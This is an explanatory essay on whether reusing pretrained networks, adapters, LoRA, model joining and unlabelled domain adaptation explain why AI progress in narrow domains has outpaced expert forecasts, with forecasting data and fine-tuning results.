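# Whether AI progress in narrow domains outpaces expert forecasts

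## The claim and the terms needed to test it

In mid-2021, a group of superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments, predicted that by June 2022 the best AI system would solve about 13% of MATH, a set of high-school math contest problems. The best system at that date solved 50%, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

Misses like that one are the main evidence for a claim about how AI now develops. According to this claim, engineers seldom build a system for a new field from scratch. They start with a network that someone else has already trained, extend it or connect it to others, and adapt it with unannotated data from the field. AI for a particular domain therefore takes less time to build, which is why progress in domains such as olympiad mathematics or reading retinal scans has been faster than panels of experts forecast.

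The two "therefores" obscure three separate statements. The first is that reuse and adaptation on unlabelled data make domain systems cheaper and quicker to build. The second is that progress in narrow domains has been faster than panels forecast. The third is that these savings caused progress to outpace the forecasts.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. Expert panels include people who build such systems. If they knew how much work a trained network saves, their forecasts already included that saving, and reuse could have made those forecasts too conservative only if it exceeded what they expected. Progress can also outpace the forecasts for reasons that have little to do with reuse, such as a laboratory spending ten times as much as anyone expected on a single training run. The claims about cost and pace can also both be true while the causal link between them is weak.

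They also need different evidence. Engineers can test the statement about cost by building the same system from scratch and from a trained network, then comparing the costs. Testing the statement about pace requires forecasts written down beforehand, with agreed rules for deciding the outcome. Such forecasts are less common than claims of fast progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* opens with the complaint that many papers call progress fast, but few people say how fast or whether anyone predicted it. The causal statement needs both kinds of evidence and a way to separate the effect of reuse from the effects of other changes in the same years.

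### Weights, labels and pretraining

Suppose a hospital wants software that reads chest scans and flags possible tumours. It will almost certainly use a neural network, which Forbus, in an essay for the OECD, describes as a large collection of simple computational units, with neurons in the brain as a loose metaphor. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

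output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The first units receive the brightness of the scan's pixels. The last one produces a number between 0 and 1, which the hospital reads as the probability of a tumour. Training changes only the weights (the w's and, by convention, the b's), and large networks have billions of them. The weights contain everything the network has learned, so reusing its skill means copying them into a network of the same design.

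Training sets the network's weights, which start out random, so its first outputs are meaningless. A program shows the network a scan, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. The right answer is a label, here a radiologist's verdict on the scan, and learning from labeled examples is called supervised learning. In 2021, a Stanford panel that reviews the field every five years wrote in AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* that most successful systems of the preceding years had relied at least partly on supervised learning.

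A hospital might have 200,000 scans in its archive but only enough money to pay radiologists to label 2,000. A network that starts from random weights would have to learn from those 2,000 what an edge is and what a rib looks like before it could learn anything about tumours. Pretraining does most of this basic learning in advance. Another organisation, with far more data and computers, has already trained a network on millions of images, and its weights respond to edges, textures and shapes. The hospital copies those weights and continues training on its own labelled scans, which is called fine-tuning. If the resulting network performs better than one that started from random weights, the improvement is called transfer. Transfer isn't guaranteed, because what a network learned from holiday photographs may be of little use on X-rays.

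That leaves 198,000 scans without labels. Self-supervised learning can use them because it takes its training targets from the data itself. AI100 gives the example of a network completing the sentence "I really enjoyed reading your...", where "book" is a likely continuation, "bicycle" is an unlikely one, and the original text provides the answer. For scans, a program can blank out a patch and have the network fill it in. This doesn't require a radiologist, so the hospital can train the network on the whole archive before training it on the labelled scans, which adapts the network to the images that the hospital's machines produce. This step is self-supervised fine-tuning, though many papers call it continued or domain-adaptive pretraining. The hospital could also connect the trained scan network to a language model that drafts the written report. This is an example of modular reuse, which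 means joining or extending previously trained networks, often with most of their weights unchanged.

To test the network, the hospital scores it on labelled scans kept out of training. Researchers across a field similarly use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare systems over the years. Examples include MATH and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions from practice tests in many subjects.

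*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score so high that the test can no longer distinguish between them. It also reports that test problems have leaked into training data across widely used benchmarks. A benchmark may therefore stop being useful before a five-year forecast of its scores comes due, and a high score may partly reflect problems the system saw in training.

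### Two meanings of "narrow"

The Stanford panel used "narrow AI" for systems that excel at specific tasks. Its example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. The panel observed that the method used to produce AlphaGo was general, but the program itself could only play Go. The hospital's scan reader is narrow in the same way. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) also uses the term in this sense. It studies how to make small, strong, specialised models, for efficiency and safety, and contrasts them with the large general-purpose models behind most recent progress.

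"Narrow" can also describe a domain rather than a system. A narrow domain is a bounded area of tasks, whether the system that does them is specialised or general. Olympiad mathematics is a narrow domain even if the system that solves the problems can also write poems.

The two senses coincided in Go in 2016, but they have since diverged because general models now hold many of the best results in particular domains. GPT-5.2, a general model from OpenAI, scored 33% on a set of problems from LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. A much larger result came in November 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's general model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean,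 a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day.

This distinction matters because much of the evidence on cost comes from specialised systems like the hospital's, while much of the evidence on pace comes from general models. Someone who calls both "narrow AI" can wrongly cite Claude's performance in mathematics as proof that scan readers have become cheap to build. Forecasting questions do little to prevent this mistake, since they typically concern the best score achieved by any system, specialised or general.

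This changes the causal statement but doesn't refute it. A general model is an extreme case of reuse, because one pretraining run serves thousands of domains. The Stanford panel partly anticipated this in 2021, when it wrote that transformer networks could reach top performance on difficult narrow tasks with little or no fine-tuning. When no fine-tuning is needed, no one builds a domain system, so the saving is hard to credit to any technique for adapting one.

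### What counts as faster than forecast

A careful forecaster predicts a score by assigning probabilities to a range of values. The median has half the probability on either side, and an interval around it contains a stated share, such as 80% or 90%.

In its loosest sense, "faster than forecast" means that an outcome was above the forecast's median. One such outcome is almost no evidence that forecasts are too slow, because half of all outcomes should land above the median if the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor who ran the 2021 contest, made his own predictions in mid-2022 for the following summer. The result on MATH fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the result on MMLU at the 66th, so MMLU progress was "faster than forecast"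 in this sense but unsurprising. Several such outcomes together are stronger evidence, since a calibrated forecaster has only a 1 in 32 chance of seeing five unrelated results all land above the median. But benchmark results are rarely unrelated. One strong new model raises many scores in the same week, so five results above the median may be little more evidence than one.

An outcome outside the stated interval is much stronger evidence against a forecast. The 2021 forecast for MATH failed by this standard, since the superforecasters had thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely. But the strength of the evidence depends on how much probability the interval covers. Forecasting sites often show only the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, which a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses half the time. Formal scoring rules can grade the whole distribution, so they don't require a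 cut-off.

Other questions name an event and ask when it will happen. For these, "faster" means earlier than the median forecast date. The same quantity can be forecast in both forms. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and gave even odds that it would reach eight hours by 2030. The median superforecaster expected nearly the same horizon for 2026, 3.5 hours, but gave even odds of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the experts.

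Forecasts of when an event will happen can make progress look faster than expected if they are checked too early, a problem that forecasts of a score on a fixed day don't have. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) asked about the famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035, with quartiles running from before 2030 to August 2045. A solution could show at any time that this median was too late, but nobody can know that it was too early until 2036. A count made in 2026 of events that forecasters expected in the 2030s can therefore find only early arrivals, however good the forecasts were.

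The median date in a survey can also depend on how analysts process the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines large surveys of AI researchers in which each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each respondent's pairs, combine the curves and read off the median, making judgement calls in both the fitting and the combining.

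The wording of a question can also determine whether a result counts as beating a forecast. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the prize problems, but the Metaculus question requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof by a mathematician working with Claude probably wouldn't qualify. A less strict question in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) also covers AI that substantially assists in solving a prize problem. The median forecast among 339 experts in industry, academia and policy was a 60% chance of this happening by 2040. Five specialist mathematicians judge what counts as substantial assistance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A proof in 2026 does not contradict a 60% chance by 2040, so the forecast to check is the probability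 the panel gave for 2027.

Sometimes a system reaches a given score earlier than forecasters expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. This may be a lead of about five years, but the benchmark's problems change over time, and GPT-5.2's score came from a single quarter's set. The problems in use in 2030 may be harder.

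### Early statements of the claim

Versions of the claim circulated well before most of these forecasts existed. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020), robot-learning researcher Alex Irpan came close to the full argument, though about general AI rather than narrow domains. He forecast when AI would match or exceed humans at at least 95% of economically valuable work, and has since published revised dates.

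| Forecast made in | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 |
| 2020 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2045 | 2070 |

Irpan based part of the 2020 revision on the argument that researchers judge the future by how hard things are with today's tools and forget that the tools also improve. Robotics researchers, for example, use computer vision as a tool, and better vision networks had driven many of the promising results in robot learning.

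Another part rested on labels, which Irpan had expected to slow progress because anyone can define a network ten times larger, but ten times as many labels take ten times the human labour. Published estimates of how much data a larger network needs differed widely. In one, the size of an image classifier grew as the 0.573 power of its data, so a network ten times larger would need 10^(1/0.573), or about 56, times as many examples. In another, for language models on a fixed computing budget, data grew as the 0.74 power of network size, so a network ten times larger would need about 5.5 times as much data. Learning without labels offered a way to avoid labelling that much data, and Irpan said it had improved "way faster than I expected".

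Irpan heavily qualifies this in the same post, because research on transfer learning, or carrying skills from one task to another, had gone more slowly than Irpan expected. The post mentions a future in which it becomes "unthinkable to train anything from scratch" only as part of a scenario that Irpan rated unlikely.

Gwern had already offered a rival explanation in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which discusses GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. Gwern was also surprised by the results but attributed them to the model's size, noting that it was more than ten times larger than any before it and that the expected diminishing returns had not set in.

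By 2024 Irpan had moved much of the way towards that view. Irpan (2024) reported that everything in the unlikely scenario had come true, but credited computing power with 80% of progress, up from 65% in the 2020 post and 50% in 2015. Algorithms for learning without labels had not improved enough to change the forecast, and the specialised transfer techniques had fallen out of use. These are one researcher's impressions, which Irpan describes as gut feeling, and they cannot establish what caused the progress.

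The causes are hard to separate. Irpan also called self-supervised methods the best available way to turn computing power and data into ability. If so, some of the 80% should be credited to those methods. According to the 2024 post, one result more or less made ChatGPT possible: a language model with 1.5 billion weights, fine-tuned on examples of instructions, outperformed one with 175 billion without that training.

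## Reusing trained networks as parts of new systems

The hospital in the earlier example copied another organisation's weights and continued training all of them, which is called full fine-tuning. For a large network, this takes a lot of storage because every new use needs its own complete copy. Most other methods avoid the copies by freezing the old weights, so that training leaves them unchanged, and training a small number of new ones. These methods differ mainly in where the new weights go.

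### A frozen network with a new output layer

In the simplest method, the frozen network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features. The only part that needs training is a new final layer, often just one weighted sum per category, which converts the features into an answer.

*DINOv3* (2025) shows how well a trained network can work as part of a new system. Its vision network has 7 billion weights and was pretrained without labels. With those weights frozen and one new linear layer added, it scored 55.9 out of 100 on ADE20k, a benchmark that requires a label for every pixel of a photograph. The best system at the time scored 63.0.

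Chest X-rays were harder. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, found that the frozen 7-billion-weight network did worse than fully fine-tuned networks about eighty times smaller. DINOv3 was not pretrained on medical images, which probably explains part of the gap. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) compared frozen networks on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and ranking every sick patient above every healthy one scores 1. Medically pretrained networks beat general ones by up to 0.10 at detecting enlarged hearts. Fine-tuning improved the general networks on most tasks but barely improved the best medical ones.

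Even medical pretraining doesn't guarantee that the features contain the information the new layer needs. Many vision networks divide an image into patches, compute a list of numbers for each patch, and then one summary list for the whole image. The new layer usually uses only the summary. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, added tiny marks and blurs to X-rays and trained classifiers to recognise the altered images. Classifiers that used the summary scored between 0.500 and 0.524, which is close to guessing. Classifiers that used only the patches under the alteration scored close to 1.0, although both sets of features came from the same run of the same network.

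The frozen network had therefore registered the marks, but the summary had lost them. This is a mismatched interface, in which the first component has information that its output doesn't pass on. Reading the right patches also worked for real nodules and calcifications, but only when the researchers supplied the lesion's location, which is what a hospital wants the software to find. The same summaries scored up to 0.913 for diseases visible in the overall anatomy, so a test on those diseases would not have exposed the problem.

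Freezing a trained network's weights can help when the images change. *Beyond Classification* (2026) tested detectors of dividing cells on tissue images from a new source. The best detector built on a frozen pathology network scored 0.735 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, while the best fine-tuned baseline scored 0.719. The fine-tuned baseline had scored highest on images from the familiar source. The difference is small, but freezing prevents the weights from fitting the peculiarities of one laboratory's slides, as they can under full fine-tuning.

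### Adapters

A new output layer can use only what the frozen network produces. Adapters are small trainable layers inside the network, so they can change the processing before the output. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019), Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues tested adapters on BERT, a language network that uses the transformer design, as most current language models do. Each of BERT's layers has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. The researchers put one adapter after each part.

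An adapter receives d numbers, compresses them to a smaller number m, applies a fixed function, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to the original input. Each adapter has 2md + d + m weights, or 132,160 when d = 1,024 and m = 64. These weights start near zero, so at first the adapter adds almost nothing to its input and the network behaves as before. Houlsby and colleagues found that training could fail if the adapter changed its input too much at the start.

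On GLUE, a benchmark of language tasks, BERT with adapters averaged 80.0 and fully fine-tuned BERT averaged 80.4. Full fine-tuning needed a separate copy of BERT for each task, or nine times BERT's weights in total, while adapters needed 1.3 times BERT's weights to cover all the tasks.

The same experiments also weakly suggest negative transfer, in which reusing a network gives a worse system than doing without it. Houlsby and colleagues ran an automated search on 17 further classification tasks, trying over 10,000 models per task on average, none of them using BERT. Fine-tuned BERT was more accurate on average, at 73.7% against 72.7%, but less accurate on five of the tasks. The gap was under two points on four of these, but on the fifth, classifying political messages, BERT scored 38.9% and the model from the search scored 43.8%. This is weak evidence of negative transfer because the models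 in the search also used pretrained text features, so the comparison is between two kinds of reuse. The results do show that the larger pretrained network is not always the better starting point.

Adapters also slow the finished system, because the extra layers have to run in sequence with the old ones. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) timed GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model. Adapters increased the time per input by 21% to 30% on single short inputs, but by only 2% to 3% when the computer processed 32 longer inputs at once.

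### Low-rank adaptation

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids this delay. A network layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. Full fine-tuning can change every number in W. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. The number of trained values is

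8 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 8 = 65,536

or 0.39% of the numbers in W. The matrix A reduces the layer's 4,096 inputs to 8 numbers, and B spreads those 8 numbers over the 4,096 outputs. The correction can therefore respond to only eight combinations of the inputs. LoRA relies on the hypothesis that adapting a pretrained network needs few such combinations.

Training starts with B at zero, so BA is zero and the network is unchanged at first. (Most implementations also multiply BA by a constant.) After training, an engineer can compute BA once and add it to W. The result is the same size as the old matrix, so the network runs at the same speed.

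For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing a hundred adapted versions and the shared base model would take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

Hu and colleagues reported that accuracy with LoRA was equal to or better than with full fine-tuning. Later results were mixed, and much of the difference seems to depend on how much new information the training data contain. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight language model on code. With about 100,000 worked examples, LoRA matched full fine-tuning at rank 256, but not at the more usual ranks of 16 and 64. With 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw code, it fell behind at every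 rank they tried.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found a similar limit in 2025 with newer models. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets of instruction and reasoning examples, but learned less efficiently once the data exceeded its capacity. It did worse with large batches, where the program processes many examples before each weight update. It also did worse when applied only to the attention layers, as Hu and colleagues had done.

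In reinforcement learning, where the training signal is a reward for correct answers, even rank 1 was enough. Thinking Machines Lab explains this by comparing the amount of information in the rewards with the number of trainable numbers in the LoRA. About 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each give 320,000 right-or-wrong rewards, or at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA for the 8-billion-weight model in that experiment has about 3 million trainable numbers.

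In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured the capacity directly by training networks to memorise random sequences, which contain no patterns to exploit. On a small test network, LoRA stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained number and full fine-tuning stored 3.95. At two to three bits each, the 65,536 numbers in the worked example could hold roughly 16 to 25 kilobytes. That may be plenty to change style or output format, but it is very little for a body of new facts.

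*GRAFT* (2026) describes a task of the second kind, in which a model must memorise a collection of scientific papers to retrieve them. LoRA performed much worse than full fine-tuning on this task. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), by contrast, adapted a vision network to acoustic images and found no distinguishable difference between the two methods, even when LoRA trained only 0.26% as many parameters as the network contains.

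| Source | Task | Measure | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | Code, worked examples | Share of problems solved | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| Biderman and colleagues | Code, 20 billion raw tokens | Share of problems solved | 0.224 | 0.263 |
| *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* | Acoustic images | Area under precision–recall curve | 0.679 | 0.698 |
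| *GRAFT* | Retrieving memorised papers | Recall in top 20 | 0.237 | 0.322 |

Some of the reported gaps between LoRA and full fine-tuning come from poor tuning. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best at about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. *GRAFT* used four times the full fine-tuning rate, so its gap might shrink with a better rate. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained small models to recognise unsafe prompts. Full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points at conventional learning rates. The lead disappeared for the one type of model on which they searched for each method's best rate.

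Claims about improved versions of LoRA have the same weakness. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) tuned nine of them alongside the original, and all performed within 1% to 2% of each other. Fewer than 30% of the 64 earlier studies they checked had tuned the learning rate.

Models that score equally on the new task can also differ on other tasks. After training on worked code examples, Biderman and colleagues' fully fine-tuned model averaged 0.414 on general reasoning tests, while their rank-64 LoRA model, which had learned less code, averaged 0.509. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA usually causes less forgetting, but traced the forgetting it does cause to strong new directions in the weight matrices that barely resemble the old ones. When they trained a model on one task after another, these directions accumulated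 and the LoRA models tended to forget more of the earlier tasks. A method that works for one adaptation may therefore work badly for a long series of them.

Alderete and colleagues found a different hidden problem in their small adapted models, which often flagged harmless prompts that looked dangerous. They flagged 27% to 66% of these prompts, while a general model with 8 billion weights that had only received instructions flagged 2% to 3%. The adapted models did beat the general model on prompts like those in the training data. The problem occurred with both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

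### Joining a vision network to a language model

The methods so far adapt one network. Engineers can also connect two, such as a vision network and a language model, so that the language model can answer questions about pictures. But a language model trained only on text cannot directly use the grids of numbers that a vision network produces.

*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) solved this with two new components that connect a frozen vision network to a frozen language model. The first converts the vision network's variable-length output into exactly 64 lists of numbers. The second is a set of attention layers, inserted between the language model's existing layers, that let it use those lists when processing text. A gate multiplies each inserted layer's output by a number that starts at zero, so the language model starts training with its original behaviour intact,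 as with adapters.

The finished system, Flamingo, takes text mixed with images or video as input and produces text. With at most 32 examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, it beat the best fine-tuned systems on 6 of 16 benchmarks. On VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, it scored 67.6 with 32 examples, compared with 80.2 for a system fine-tuned on 444,000 examples.

DeepMind avoided retraining Flamingo's language model, but building the connector was still a large project. The largest Flamingo has 80 billion weights. The language model accounts for 70 billion of them, and the new layers account for most of the rest. DeepMind trained these layers on material from 43 million web pages and more than 2 billion captioned images.

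Frozen parts are harder to reuse for robot control, because the output is no longer text. In a typical system, a pretrained vision-language model processes camera images and an instruction, and a newly added network, the action expert, produces joint movements. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence first tried freezing the vision-language model, and the robot succeeded in 0% of trials. They attribute the failure to the model never having trained on robot data, so that its features lacked what the action expert needed.

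Training everything together caused a different failure. The action expert starts with random weights, and the corrections that training sends back through it disturb the pretrained model. One robot told to put a spoon in a bin picked up a piece of trash instead. Driess and colleagues blocked those corrections from reaching the pretrained model. That model learns separately, by predicting robot actions written as tokens and by continuing to train on ordinary images and text, while the action expert learns to turn the model's features into smooth movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a November survey, lists this technique among the current refinements and calls producing actions the most actively explored part of the field.

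Freezing doesn't always fail in robotics. In *MAPS* (2025), freezing the language part of one robot model brought success close to zero on one simulated benchmark, while freezing its vision part usually improved results. *VLA-Adapter* (2025) compared two designs with frozen vision-language models. The design that worked adds trainable tokens to the model's input, which can learn to extract what the action network needs, and the design without them failed. *ELMO* (2026) includes experiments with SmolVLA, a smaller robot model that also keeps its vision-language part frozen and trains the action expert and the layers around it. Whether a frozen network can serve as a component seems to depend heavily on whether the new weights can access the information inside it.

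### Merging fine-tuned models

Merging combines several fine-tuned versions of one network into a single network, usually without further training. The inputs are the original weights W and the fine-tuned versions W₁ and W₂. The engineer subtracts the original from each version to find what fine-tuning changed, scales the changes and adds both to the original:

W_merged = W + λ₁(W₁ − W) + λ₂(W₂ − W)

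When both λs are one half, this is a plain average. The merged model is the same size as one of the original models and, if the merge succeeds, can do both tasks.

The simplest failure is cancellation. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, fine-tuning on medical text raises it to 0.58, and fine-tuning on contracts lowers it to 0.42. The average is 0.50, which removes both changes. Models can also interfere when no single weight conflicts. If both versions come from LoRA and the engineer adds both corrections at full strength, a merged layer computes

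Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

for an input x. When x comes from a contract, the medical correction B₁A₁x is still in the sum, and it is rarely zero. The next layer then receives an input that neither fine-tuned model produced during training. Scaling the corrections down reduces this interference, but it also weakens what each model learned.

Merging also requires networks that were trained from the same starting weights. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, so unit 12 in one network may have the same function as unit 700 in another that started from different random weights. Averaging the two networks' weights position by position would mix unrelated functions.

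An engineer can avoid these problems by keeping the corrections separate. Thinking Machines Lab points out that one server can hold a base model and many LoRA adapters in memory and apply the right adapter to each request. This is somewhat slower and uses some extra storage, and it doesn't combine both skills in one answer.

### What engineers find when they reuse models

All of these methods start from a trained network, which engineers usually get from a public repository such as Hugging Face. *S-LoRA* (2023) reports that people had already created hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters for language and image models. A good repository entry includes the weights, the network's design, a licence, a version number and tests, but many entries include much less.

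*Reusing Deep Learning Models* (Davis, Jajal and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of the problems with reusing models. Engineers often find several implementations of the same idea and struggle to tell which one is faithful or trustworthy. Many are research prototypes with little testing or documentation. Adapting a model requires costly rounds of evaluation. Deployment is also difficult because some operations run only on certain hardware, and engineers reported knowing of no "push-button" way to move a network between devices. The review doesn't estimate how much time or money these problems take. They matter for the claim about cost because a comparison of training bills leaves them out, and a team that saves months of training may spend some of that time choosing and testing a model.

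Defects in a reused network also carry over to the new system. *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a developer who fine-tunes a public image classifier to recognise 200 kinds of bird. The bird dataset is too small to change most of the original weights much. An attacker can therefore download the public classifier, find slightly altered images that fool it, and expect many of them to fool the bird classifier too.

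Adapters can also expose the data of the people who share them. Tan and colleagues planted secret two-digit numbers in training data. An adapter trained on the written answers stored 92% of the information in those numbers, while the same adapter trained by reinforcement learning stored none.

### How modular the reuse is

Software engineers call a component modular if they can remove, test or replace it without changing the rest of the program. Qi and colleagues tried to obtain such components from trained networks. Their tool, SeaM, gives every weight a switch, initially on, and adds a new output layer for the smaller task. It then searches for the switch settings that minimise

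prediction error + α × share of weights kept

where α sets the importance of removing weights. On four image-classification networks and eight datasets, the resulting models kept 10% of the original weights on average and were 5.85% more accurate on the smaller task. They ran in 42% less time. Systems built from them inherited 57% fewer defects than systems built from whole networks.

These results show that a small part of a network can be enough for a narrow task, but not that trained networks consist of modules. SeaM must search for the relevant weights again for each task, and nothing in the original network marks where one function ends and another begins. The experiments also used image classifiers, which are much simpler than current general models.

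The word "modular" fits adapters better. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library, treats modularity as one of their two defining properties, and an engineer can attach or remove an adapter without changing the base network. But an adapter contains corrections to one particular set of weights, so it is of little use with a different base network and won't fit at all if the layers differ in size. Flamingo's connector has the same limitation. DeepMind trained it for one vision network and one language model, and replacing either would mean training it again.

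"Modular" is therefore a fairly accurate term for systems that join whole networks or switch between adapters, but it is misleading if it suggests a stock of separate skills that engineers can combine freely. Most reuse takes an entire pretrained network, including the parts the new task doesn't need. A domain system built this way depends on the quality of its base network, and its builders have to repeat the adaptation to benefit from a better one. Faster progress in a domain may then come more from better base networks than from a growing collection of reusable parts.

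## Adapting a network to a domain with unlabelled data

The hospital in the earlier example had far more unlabelled scans than labelled ones. How much the unlabelled scans help depends partly on the training task engineers build from them. Three kinds of task are common.

### Where the training targets come from

Language models learn by next-token prediction. For a text made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training reduces this loss:

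L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, based on the tokens before it. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the loss is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens in the text.

Suppose a radiology report contains the phrase "no tumour seen" and each word is one token. A general model gives "no" a probability of 0.10, "tumour" 0.05 and "seen" 0.50. With natural logarithms, the loss is 2.30 + 3.00 + 0.69 = 5.99. After training on thousands of reports, the model might give the same words 0.20, 0.25 and 0.80, for a loss of 1.61 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 3.22. Researchers often convert the loss to perplexity, e^(L/n), where L is the total loss and n is the number of tokens. Here perplexity falls from 7.4 to 2.9, which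 means the trained model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.9 equally likely words at each step. The loss gives no extra weight to medically important words, so a model can reduce it a lot by learning stock phrases.

Masked prediction hides a random set of tokens, M, and uses the text on both sides to predict them:

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | all tokens outside M), summed over the tokens i in M

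Protein models are often trained to predict a hidden 15% of the amino acids in a sequence. Image models can be trained to predict the pixels in hidden patches, with the error measured against the real pixels. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* reports that about 75% of each image is hidden when training RETFound, a network for retinal images. The review suggests that predicting pixels suits the tiny blood-vessel damage that eye doctors look for, but adds that nobody seems to have tested this.

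Contrastive learning trains a network to match pieces of data that belong together, such as two crops of the same photograph:

L = −log [e^s(a,b) / (e^s(a,b) + e^s(a,c₁) + … + e^s(a,cₖ))]

Here b is the true partner of a, the c's are distractors, and s measures how similar the network's features are for two pieces. If the true partner scores 2 and each of two distractors scores 0, the fraction is 7.39/9.39, or 0.79, and the loss is 0.24. (Most implementations also divide the scores by a constant.)

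### The usual pipeline

The hospital's three steps are the usual ones: general pretraining, continued training on unlabelled data from the domain (often with the same objective), and fine-tuning on a small labelled set. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) tested whether the middle step helps. They started with RoBERTa, a language model pretrained by masked prediction on 160 gigabytes of text, and trained separate copies of it further on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews. The biomedical collection alone had 7.55 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each copy on two labelled classification tasks from its domain.

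To check that any gain came from the domain rather than extra training, they also adapted RoBERTa to an unrelated domain before each task. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for five of the eight tasks.

| Task | Labelled examples | No continued pretraining | Unrelated domain | Same domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between chemicals and proteins | 4,169 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 84.2 |
| Purpose of a citation in a computer science paper | 1,688 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 75.4 |
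| Whether a news article is extremely partisan | 515 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 88.2 |
| Topic of a news article | 115,000 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| Sentiment of a film review | 20,000 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 95.4 |

Training on a task's own domain improved results on seven of the eight tasks, while training on an unrelated one usually made them worse. The 12-point gain on citations is less reliable than it looks, because that test had only 139 examples and the unadapted model's score varied a lot between runs. News topics probably showed no gain because RoBERTa's pretraining already included news. Further training on news even made the model slightly worse at predicting unseen news articles.

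Gururangan and colleagues also tried continuing training on only the text of the task's own examples, which takes much less computation. On one biomedical task, this was nearly 60 times faster than training on the whole biomedical collection. It beat training on the whole domain on five of the eight tasks. But a model adapted to one task's text usually did worse on the other task from the same domain than a model adapted to that other task's text.

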